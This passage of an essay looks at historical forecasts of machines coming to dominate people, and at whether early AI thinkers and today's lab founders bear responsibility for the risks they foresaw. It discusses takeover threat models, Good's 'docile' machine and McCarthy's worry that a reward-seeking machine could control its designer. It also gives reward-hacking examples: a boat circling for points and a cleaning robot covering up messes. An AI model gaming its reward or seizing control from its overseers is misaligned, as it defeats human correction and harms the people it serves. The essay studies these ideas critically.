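Popper's objection also weakens forecasts of dominance more than forecasts of capability. Someone who predicts capable machines assumes that people will eventually find something they are looking for, whereas someone who predicts that machines will rule assumes that people won't find a way to control them. Malthus made the same kind of assumption about food and was wrong. McDonough adds that Marx's own books made his predictions less likely to come true, because capitalists could read them and change their practices. People who build AI can likewise read Wiener and Good and change theirs.

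### Four premises at three dates

The argument that machines will come to dominate requires at least four premises: that thought can be mechanized, that machines will keep improving, that people benefit from using them, and that the more capable party ends up in control. The evidence for these premises changed a great deal from Butler's letter in 1863 to Turing's talks in 1951 and Good's description of the ultraintelligent machine in 1965.

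In 1863 there was little evidence that thought could be mechanized. George Boole had turned part of logic into algebra in 1854, and Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer but never built it. By 1951 Turing had published his 1936 proof, and computers were running in several countries. By 1965 programs had done things people had regarded as thinking. The Logic Theorist of 1956 had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to play better than Samuel.

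At all three dates, the premise that machines would keep improving rested on a trend. Butler could look back on about 150 years of steam engines. Turing had only three years of experience with stored-program computers, and Moore based his 1965 projection on data that began in 1959. It was obvious throughout that people gain by using machines, from the cotton mills to the office computers of the 1960s.

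The evidence that control follows ability hardly changed from Butler to Good. Butler compared machines' future power over people with people's power over horses and dogs, but he could also have noticed that kings often gave orders to ministers much cleverer than themselves. Turing added almost no evidence. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, so he treated control as an open question. Nobody at any of the three dates had seen a conflict between a machine and its owners over something important, let alone one that the machine won.

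Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that they all are:

| Premise | 1863 | 1951 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought can be mechanized | 15% | 50% | 70% |
| Machines keep improving | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| People gain by using them | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| **Very capable machines** (the first three multiplied) | 10% | 38% | 60% |
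| Control follows ability | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Machine dominance** (all four multiplied) | 1% | 4% | 6% |

The 1863 column matches the imaginary observer's original estimates. By 1965 the estimate for dominance is six times as high, although nobody has learned anything new about control. Even if the first three premises become certain, the estimate can't rise above 10%, the probability the observer gives the fourth. Someone who put the fourth premise at 90% would get 54% for 1965, and the evidence of the time could not have shown which of the two figures was better.

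A reasonable person in 1965 could have expected very capable machines without knowing when they would arrive. In 1863, a reasonable person could have taken the possibility seriously but had too little evidence to expect it. In neither year were there good grounds for expecting machines to rule. Butler's 1863 prediction that machines would rule could count as knowledge only if it comes true, which is still undecided. Even if it does, he will have been right for reasons that didn't support the prediction.

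### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

Anyone who makes these estimates in 2026 already knows that capable machines arrived. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, he describes giving students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, along with four possible outcomes. One event was the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal.

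Some students were told nothing about how the event ended. The others read one more sentence, which presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Different groups got different endings, so most of these students received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. For the Gurkha war, in groups of about 20, the averages were:

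| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every comparison, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability. On average, the probability rose by 10.8 percentage points and the odds roughly doubled. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one class, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

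In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who weren't. A modern reader does something very similar when deciding what a sensible Victorian should have foreseen.

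People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, if the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the wider literature, counts more than 800 scholarly papers and reports that the bias appears around the world, in young and old. The bias is almost certainly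 real, but its size in any particular case is hard to estimate.

A reader could roughly correct for hindsight by halving the odds. If someone in 2026 thinks an informed Victorian should have given capable machines a 50% chance, the corrected figure is 33%. The correction may well need to be larger, because one sentence about an obscure war was enough to double the odds in Fischhoff's experiments, and people today have had years of news about AI.

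We don't yet know whether machines will become dominant, so hindsight can't distort estimates of it as directly. But a reader impressed by Butler's remarks about self-regulating machines may also give him credit for the rest of the letter. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who find the past unsurprising may be in for many surprises in the future. Anyone who thinks all this was obvious in 1863 will probably trust today's forecasters too much.

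### Remembered prophets and ruling horses

Readers also tend to remember the old writers whose predictions came true. Suppose that 200 Victorian writers had each predicted one of 20 possible futures at random. Around ten of them would have predicted whichever future came about, and their books would now seem uncanny, while hardly anyone would read the other 190.

Satire is particularly weak evidence of foresight because satirists often reverse who is in charge. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift described a country where rational horses rule over brutish humans, and nobody takes this as a forecast. A satirist in an age of steam engines was likely to try the same reversal with machines sooner or later.

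Bayes's rule shows how much such a satire should change anyone's mind:

odds after reading = odds before × P(satire | machines will rule) / P(satire | they won't)

Suppose there was a 90% chance that some satirist of the period would write about ruling machines, whether or not machines would one day rule. The satire is then no evidence either way, and a reader who gave machine dominance a 10% chance beforehand should still give it 10% afterward. If the chance of such a satire were 80% in a world where machines would never rule, the reader should move from 10% to about 11%. To move from 10% to 50%, the satire would have to be nine times as likely in a world where machines would one day rule. That is hard to believe, since writers in either world would have seen the same steam engines.

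This concerns only the fact that somebody wrote such a thing, not the quality of the argument. The Erewhonian scholar's point about competition deserves as much weight as it would in an economics journal, but its 1872 date adds almost none.

### Forecasts that failed

Some confident forecasts failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." Even Good pushed back his dates. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994.

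In a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that people often exaggerate the early hype. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Yet in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that involves rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. His date was badly wrong, but his view of where people would keep an advantage has held up well, since people still do nearly all the plumbing even though AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

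Minsky may never have made his most notorious forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald." Minsky later endorsed an estimate by John McCarthy, another founder of AI, that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years.

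Less famous researchers were more cautious. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near artificial intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022. The forecasts people still quote are the boldest, which makes the field look more reckless than it was.

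Forecasts of what machines would never do have also failed. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess without also being generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong, since it could only play chess. Some early AI researchers had made a more hopeful version of the same mistake, thinking that understanding great chess would reveal how all intelligence works. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the leading early critic of AI, mocked computers' poor chess in 1965 and lost to a chess program two years later. But he was right that the methods of the time wouldn't produce general intelligence, and Muehlhauser thinks he would probably have found Dreyfus persuasive.

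An undated forecast that machines will one day do something, like Vinge's undated Singularity, can be proved right but never wrong. The reverse is true of a forecast that they never will. Over time, events can therefore only favor the people who believed in the machines, even if their reasons were poor. Their dated forecasts are a fairer test, and most of the famous ones failed.

### How good the long-range record is

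Studies disagree about how accurate futurists are in general. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, discussed a project in which the consultancy Arb Research scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He concluded that futurists' track record seemed fine, contrary to the common view that such predictions are nearly worthless. But the programmer Dan Luu found that every futurist whose predictions he could evaluate had a poor record. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid picking ones who would suit his argument.

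The disagreement is hard to settle because old predictions are often vague, and because a forecaster's success rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Being right half the time is impressive if each prediction had a one-in-ten chance of coming true, but no better than guessing by coin flip if each had an even chance.

Modern forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament held in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were "superforecasters," people with outstanding records at predicting events. Both groups underestimated AI. They gave these probabilities to results that AI went on to achieve:

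| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about every technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

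Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Popper was right that a trend isn't a law, but over two or three years it was a better guide than most people's judgment. (This was partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.)

Forecasts of AI progress over a single year have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

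Longer forecasts went wrong again in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that were each given a million-dollar prize in 2000. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, it was about 6% for the first year. But as Williams reports, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

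The experts gave such a result a 60% chance, so they thought it was more likely than not, and their estimate wasn't necessarily a mistake. They correctly predicted the direction of AI progress but were too cautious about its speed.

### Direction and date

The famous forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s mostly expected capable machines sooner than they arrived, while the experts of 2022 and 2025 expected particular achievements later than they happened. No simple rule, such as always adding twenty years, would therefore correct the dates. Forecasts of direction have been more accurate. Turing, Simon, Minsky and Good all correctly expected machines to take on more and more intellectual work.

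But direction is also easier to predict than timing. In 1863, a coin toss would have had an even chance of correctly answering whether machines would ever do intellectual work. Someone asked to name the decade had at least sixteen to choose from before the 2020s, so a random guess would almost certainly have been wrong. Forecasters have also struggled to predict the order of achievements. Simon was right that rough physical work would be among the last to be automated, but he and many others expected too much from chess.

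Even the direction is unsettled for machine dominance, and a good record of predicting capability may not help anyone predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on questions already resolved with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, including those from AI, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030, and the results may show whether accuracy over eight years is a better guide.

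## Were the early thinkers responsible for what followed?

Nobody in 1965 had good grounds for expecting machines to rule, but the people who worked on them could still be to blame for ignoring a risk of it. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't expect to meet another car, but he is to blame for taking the risk even if the road is empty. The early thinkers' work has so far led to very capable machines and not to machine dominance, so nobody can yet be to blame for causing dominance.

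### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held people responsible for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew what they were doing, as Coeckelbergh (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. He assumes that machines can't meet these conditions, which leaves responsibility with people.

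It is often hard to say who is responsible for harm caused by a technology. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, those who might have been responsible included the software's developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The problem grows over time, because developers pass software on to others who may use it for something else. Coeckelbergh's example is medical face recognition that ends up in police surveillance. Thousands of people made choices in the more than 70 years between Turing's 1950 article and today's language models.

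The epistemic condition, which concerns knowledge, doesn't excuse everyone who didn't know. In her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know the danger, but he would have if he had kept up with his medical journals. He is clearly to blame for not reading them. It is less clear that he is to blame for the blindness, since he was trying to help when he gave the oxygen.

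Gideon Rosen argued in 2003 that ignorance is blameworthy only if it traces back to a time when the person knew they were doing wrong. A doctor who sincerely believed he didn't need to read journals would then be innocent. Rosen concluded that people can rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the doctor is blameworthy if he could reasonably have been expected to do better and his ignorance came from a fault such as laziness or arrogance. Rosen would excuse an AI researcher who sincerely thought the idea of machines in control was silly. FitzPatrick would want to know why the researcher thought so and whether he had looked into it.

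Turing, Good and Michie can't claim they were unaware that machines might become dominant, because all three raised the possibility themselves. They didn't know how probable it was, and they couldn't have found out from the research published at the time.

### Foreseeable harm and other people's choices

Judges have had to make the epistemic condition precise enough to decide who pays for accidents. In the common law of negligence, a careless person is generally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. The law sets this limit because people can't guard against a danger they have no reason to suspect.

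Whether a court finds that harm was foreseeable can depend on the evidence it hears, as two rulings on the same fire show. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked oil into Sydney harbor, and sparks from welding at a wharf set it alight. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the ship's operators weren't liable to the wharf's owner, because they couldn't reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In 1966 it decided a claim from the owners of two other ships damaged in the fire. On different evidence, the judges found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognized a small risk of fire. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so he had no good reason to ignore that risk.

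Foreseeability is easier to establish for judging responsibility than for forecasting. I. J. Good had too little evidence to expect machines to take control, but he may have had enough to treat it as a real risk.

Later choices by other people weaken the link between an act and a harm. If a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife, the shop that sold it isn't normally liable, because the customer decided to do it. The exception is a person whose job was to prevent that choice. In 1962 seven boys from a British youth prison slipped away from their sleeping guards and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords ruled in 1970 that the guards could have owed the yacht's owners a duty of care, because the guards were there to stop the boys from escaping.

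Turing was more like the shopkeeper, because nobody had put him in charge of the people who later took up his ideas. The head of a laboratory is more like a guard, at least for the laboratory's own work.

### Five days on Lake Como

In June 1972 ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who directed a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, had spent almost two years arranging the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for it.

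Four others were academic computer scientists: John McCarthy, Cordell Green, Peter Landin and John Alan Robinson. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor." Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a full member, but the villa's director listed her with the other wives. No record of her contributions survives. The director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

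Michie first planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker." In April 1971 he meant it to cover threats such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. By the time it took place, the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research," and the agenda included benefits. The new title made it easier to discuss what machines might do without addressing the attendees' own responsibilities.

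They were nevertheless specific about the risks. Green's outline of their discussions lists the dangers that people would lose their freedom as machines took over their decisions, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. It also mentions automatic networks that run cities with no regard for human values, help for "political megalomaniacs," new techniques for detecting and coercing dissenters, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence." The first two risks come very close to machine dominance. The group separately listed people merging with machines as a possibility that might be good or bad.

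They also discussed precautions: governments could monitor who had access to large databases, and researchers could write programs that explained other programs. In his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) added audits of computer programs and training for their users. He worried that city dwellers would come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled.

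At the villa, Michie gave everyone the same questionnaire on the first and last days. It asked when machines would match adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over." According to Powell, Michie then put the questions to 67 computer scientists, though *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear whether he ran that poll himself. This is the survey whose predicted dates Muehlhauser cites. Most respondents thought success would enrich human intellectual and cultural life. About half of those who answered the takeover question called the risk "negligible," most of the rest called it "substantial," and a few chose "overwhelming."

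Work on a bridge would stop if nearly half its engineers saw a substantial risk of collapse. The computer scientists' situation was different because they had nothing to test the way engineers test steel. The question was also about an ultimate takeover that might be centuries away, whereas engineers know roughly when a bridge will carry traffic.

The group at the villa signed a joint conclusion for the Rockefeller Foundation. They acknowledged "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" of computing and automation, but committed nobody to acting on them. They wrote that more time was needed for machine intelligence to be "developed to any significant ..."

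### Whether it was really too early

Powell calls the excuse that 1972 was too early to speculate "disingenuous." The group had, after all, spent five days speculating. In his planned speech, McCarthy was confident about the benefits and predicted that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better." So he was willing to rely on a forecast when it gave a reason to wait.

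Powell also cites funding as a possible reason that a meeting about threats became one about threats and benefits. The mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a report for the British government that criticized Michie's kind of research, and Michie knew before he set the final agenda that the report threatened his funding.

The best defense of the group is that acting on a danger requires more knowledge than speculating about it. A doctor can list the ways a patient might fall ill without prescribing anything. Most of the group's fears concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. Powell herself notes that researchers later largely abandoned the methods of 1972 in favor of neural networks, and that many of the predicted harms came from methods the group had not considered. Detailed rules for the programs of 1972 might have done little to control their successors.

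McCarthy had also thought about the danger more carefully than he would have needed to if he only wanted an excuse. Before the meeting he told Michie that machines of human intelligence might be five years away or five hundred. He warned that a self-improving machine built to make its designer press a reward button might do so more easily by controlling the designer than by pleasing him. But he considered the existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous, which was true in 1972.

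The evidence about motives is thin as well. The phrase "too early to speculate" comes from a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, which also says McCarthy refused to attend a meeting that he in fact attended. The clearest doubt in the archives comes from Balfour, a banker with no research grant to protect, who told Michie he was unsure whether "the time is yet right to embark on any such exercise."

"Disingenuous" fairly describes the claim that it was too early to speculate, but it is a harsh word for the belief that it was too early to restrict research. Still, people who put off a decision about a serious risk should say when they will return to it. The joint conclusion named no date or machine achievement that would reopen the question.

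Michie tried to reopen the subject. He asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study, although Balfour told him the others showed little interest. He planned further meetings on the Greek island of Spetses for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but couldn't find enough money or participants for any of them. He turned to a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams, raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and proposed a course for Edinburgh undergraduates.

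### A small chance of a very large harm

Whether the others should have supported Michie's study depends partly on what it would have cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this idea into algebra. A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while its attendant was away, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that a person owes a precaution when:

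B < P × L

Here *B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an attendant costs $30 a day and prevents the loss of a barge and cargo worth $25,000. If the daily chance of losing them is 1 in 500, the expected loss is $50 and the owner should pay for the attendant. If it is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only $5 and he doesn't need to.

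When a precaution lowers a risk without removing it, *P* should be the reduction in the chance of harm. Suppose machine dominance would kill all of the nearly four billion people alive in 1972. This is the worst case, and it might kill no one. At $1 million per life, *L* is about $4 quadrillion. Michie's study would have cost around $10,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Stopping AI research worldwide would have cost far more, mainly in lost benefits, which for illustration might come to $10 trillion.

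| Fall in the chance of disaster | Average harm avoided | Worth a $10,000 study? | Worth a $10 trillion halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $40 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4 trillion | Yes | No |
| 1 in a million | $4 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in a trillion | $4,000 | No | No |

Halting research would have been justified if it lowered the danger by more than 1 in 400, but nobody in 1972 could tell whether it would. The computer scientists in the poll had much the same evidence, and their answers ranged from "negligible" to "overwhelming." A critic who condemns the researchers for carrying on can assume a reduction of 1 in 100, a defender can assume 1 in 1,000, and the evidence of the time doesn't favor either figure.

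A precaution such as halting research might also have made things worse, because careless researchers might have continued after the most careful ones stopped. If a halt is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however large the possible loss.

The study is easier to defend, because it would have been worth its price if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 400 billion. But the same arithmetic would justify a $10,000 study of any of the countless catastrophes someone could imagine, so there must first be some evidence that the danger is real. A large minority of the people who knew the machines best had called the risk substantial, which is a much better reason for a study than imagination alone.

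### Weizenbaum's charge

Michie's reading for the meeting included an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how much people read into it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) described how people could lose control to machines that weren't especially intelligent. Teams of programmers spend years patching together an enormous system, and by the time it comes into use most of them have left. Nobody understands it well enough to change it safely, and it can't be turned off because too many people depend on it.

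He had seen this happen with the operating systems of large computers, which nobody could replace even though everyone disliked them. He thought the same was true of more important systems, such as those that selected bombing targets in Vietnam. The officials who relied on them believed they were still making policy, but he wrote that no human was responsible anymore for "what the machine says." He also rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, which the next section examines.

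In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum called the leading AI researchers an "artificial intelligentsia" and accused them of failing to question what their work did to humanity. According to *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976), he argued that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. He also argued that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience can't be put into language, so people shouldn't give them tasks that need such understanding. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects."

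In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own book, where he wrote that he could see "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he expected that intelligence to remain alien to some human concerns, because a computer doesn't grow up as a person does. He opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, because he thought it would teach patients to see themselves as objects.

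Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied that almost any research useful enough to matter in the next century, including work on energy and transportation, would have side effects that nobody could foresee. This objection is strong because Weizenbaum's rule amounts to Hand's test without the probability of harm or the burden of the precaution, so it would forbid far too much. Buchanan preferred Wiener's policy of dividing work between people and computers according to what suits each. He wanted programs that could show their reasoning, so that a manager could understand a result well enough to accept responsibility for it. He also admitted that programs were hard to understand and that some managers had already given up responsibility to technology.

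In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, tried to restate the book's concerns more calmly. He accepted that computers could act in ways nobody anticipated, but insisted that "a human is responsible for any act of a machine." This is a good rule for preventing excuses, but it doesn't specify which human is responsible, or what to do when nobody could have predicted the act.

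McCarthy was more worried about the critics. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that campaigners for technology assessment were wrongly seeking "power of approval over scientific work" and that Weizenbaum was helping them. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy asked how a graduate student could be sure of not doing such research. He challenged Weizenbaum to a public debate at MIT. Michie, despite his interest in the subject, sided with the researchers and, Powell reports, dismissed Weizenbaum's book as "demagogy."

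The quarrel continued for years. After Weizenbaum attacked a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, The New York Review of Books printed an open letter in which they complained that he treated them as "either your favorite charlatans or your favorite archfiends." The two accusations could both be true if, as Weizenbaum had written in 1972, most of the harm came from powers that people wrongly attributed to computers. In that case, exaggerating what a machine can do is dangerous even if the machine works poorly, and scientists can control what they claim much more easily than what their successors build.

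His 1976 rule was too broad, but his observation about dependence was better supported than any prediction that superior machines would seize control, because some of the systems he described already existed. A researcher who ignored his warning would therefore have less excuse than one who ignored Good's.

### What anyone could usefully have done

Weizenbaum warned in his book that bringing computers into some human activities "may constitute an irreversible commitment," in a passage that Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced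 roads.

The psychologist Richard Gregory had made a similar point in a paper that Michie circulated before the Serbelloni meeting. He wrote that horse-drawn buses led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and that the residents fell ill. People probably would not have foreseen this, however much they thought about buses.

Collingridge advised people to choose options they could easily reverse and to keep watching for mistakes, rather than try harder to predict the future. His advice gives a fairer standard for judging the early thinkers, because they could have met it without knowing how things would turn out.

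Biologists of the same period could act usefully because the danger they saw was specific. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, the next year and agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. They feared that something infectious would escape from a laboratory, so they knew which experiments to stop and what to contain. The group on Lake Como couldn't have named an experiment whose suspension would have kept people in control.

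A person's options also depend on whether they originated an idea, warned about it or built the machines. A person who publishes an idea loses control of it almost at once. Warning about a danger doesn't make someone responsible for it, although a vivid warning can make the dangerous thing sound attractive. A builder can stop or add safeguards at any point, and can gain more control over time while learning more about the machine.

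Turing did a little of all three. Gonçalves notes that writers have often portrayed Turing as an irresponsible scientist like Frankenstein, and rejects that portrayal. The two conditions for blame support Gonçalves. Turing died in 1954, before AI was an organized field, so he had very little control over what came later, and he had no way to estimate the risk. He could have helped most by saying plainly whether he meant his remark about machines taking control. A serious paper on how to keep a learning machine correctable would have taken him a few months and given others somewhere to start.

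Good mainly originated an idea and warned about it. Yet his article on ultraintelligent machines was largely about how to build one, and Powell points out that it dealt only briefly with ethical problems. Good made a safe outcome depend on the machine being docile, but didn't work out what docility would require. He could have started on that question with pencil and paper, using Wiener's point that a machine may pursue exactly the purpose it was given and still do harm. His 1970 call for an association to study the subject was a sensible precaution that took little effort.

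Michie built programs and had a laboratory, staff and students, so he had the most control of the three. He could have opened his own programs to audit. He could also have repeated his poll every few years and published the results, which would have shown whether experts were growing more worried as machines improved. He couldn't have controlled research in other countries, and after Lighthill's report he struggled to fund his own. He also did more than anyone else at the villa to keep the question open. The colleagues who signed the joint conclusion and then lost interest have a weaker defense, because he asked them for little more than their time. Even so, nobody can show that another meeting would have changed the machines that exist today.

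## Are builders responsible if someone else would have built it?

The founders of today's leading AI companies are building very capable machines, and several of them described the dangers before they started. They therefore can't defend themselves, as the computer scientists on Lake Como could, by saying that nobody yet knows how to build the machines they are discussing. Many of them instead make the replaceability argument, that somebody else would have built the machines anyway.

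### What the builders knew

Shane Legg cofounded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview, he called advanced AI his "number 1 risk for this century," just ahead of an engineered pathogen. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four other researchers in 2016. It discusses accidents, such as a cleaning robot earning its reward by covering up a mess, rather than extinction. By 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

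Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the company's early years, convinced that they could see what was coming and "a little frightened" by it. In 2016 they published a video of an AI system playing a boat-racing game. The boat drove in circles, hitting the same targets for points and repeatedly catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Amodei loved the boat because it showed the safety problem so well. By 2025 Clark was "deeply afraid," partly because AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors, and he felt "a lot of responsibility" for his own role and his company's.

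In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Altman, Amodei, Legg and Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, all signed it.

None of these people can claim they didn't know about the risk, but knowing about a risk is different from knowing that harm will follow. Extinction is also different from machine dominance. A machine could help someone start a pandemic without making any decisions itself, and machines could rule people who live comfortably. The builders' evidence about who would end up in control was only slightly better than I. J. Good's in 1965. The boat showed that a machine can pursue the wrong goal, but its makers could still switch it off.

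### Warnings that attracted builders

Some of the warnings helped start the companies. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a 2010 conference. The institute that organized it, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had cofounded, warned about superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had taken up Yudkowsky's concerns, also invested in DeepMind and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

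Fear of other builders had a similar effect. OpenAI's founders worried about what Google might do with AGI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety.

Altman's remark is weak evidence of how much the warnings mattered, because it was partly a jab at a critic. DeepMind might also have found funding elsewhere, so those who gave warnings can use the replaceability argument too. They have a better claim to it than the builders do, because they were trying to prevent the harm.

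### The normal excuse

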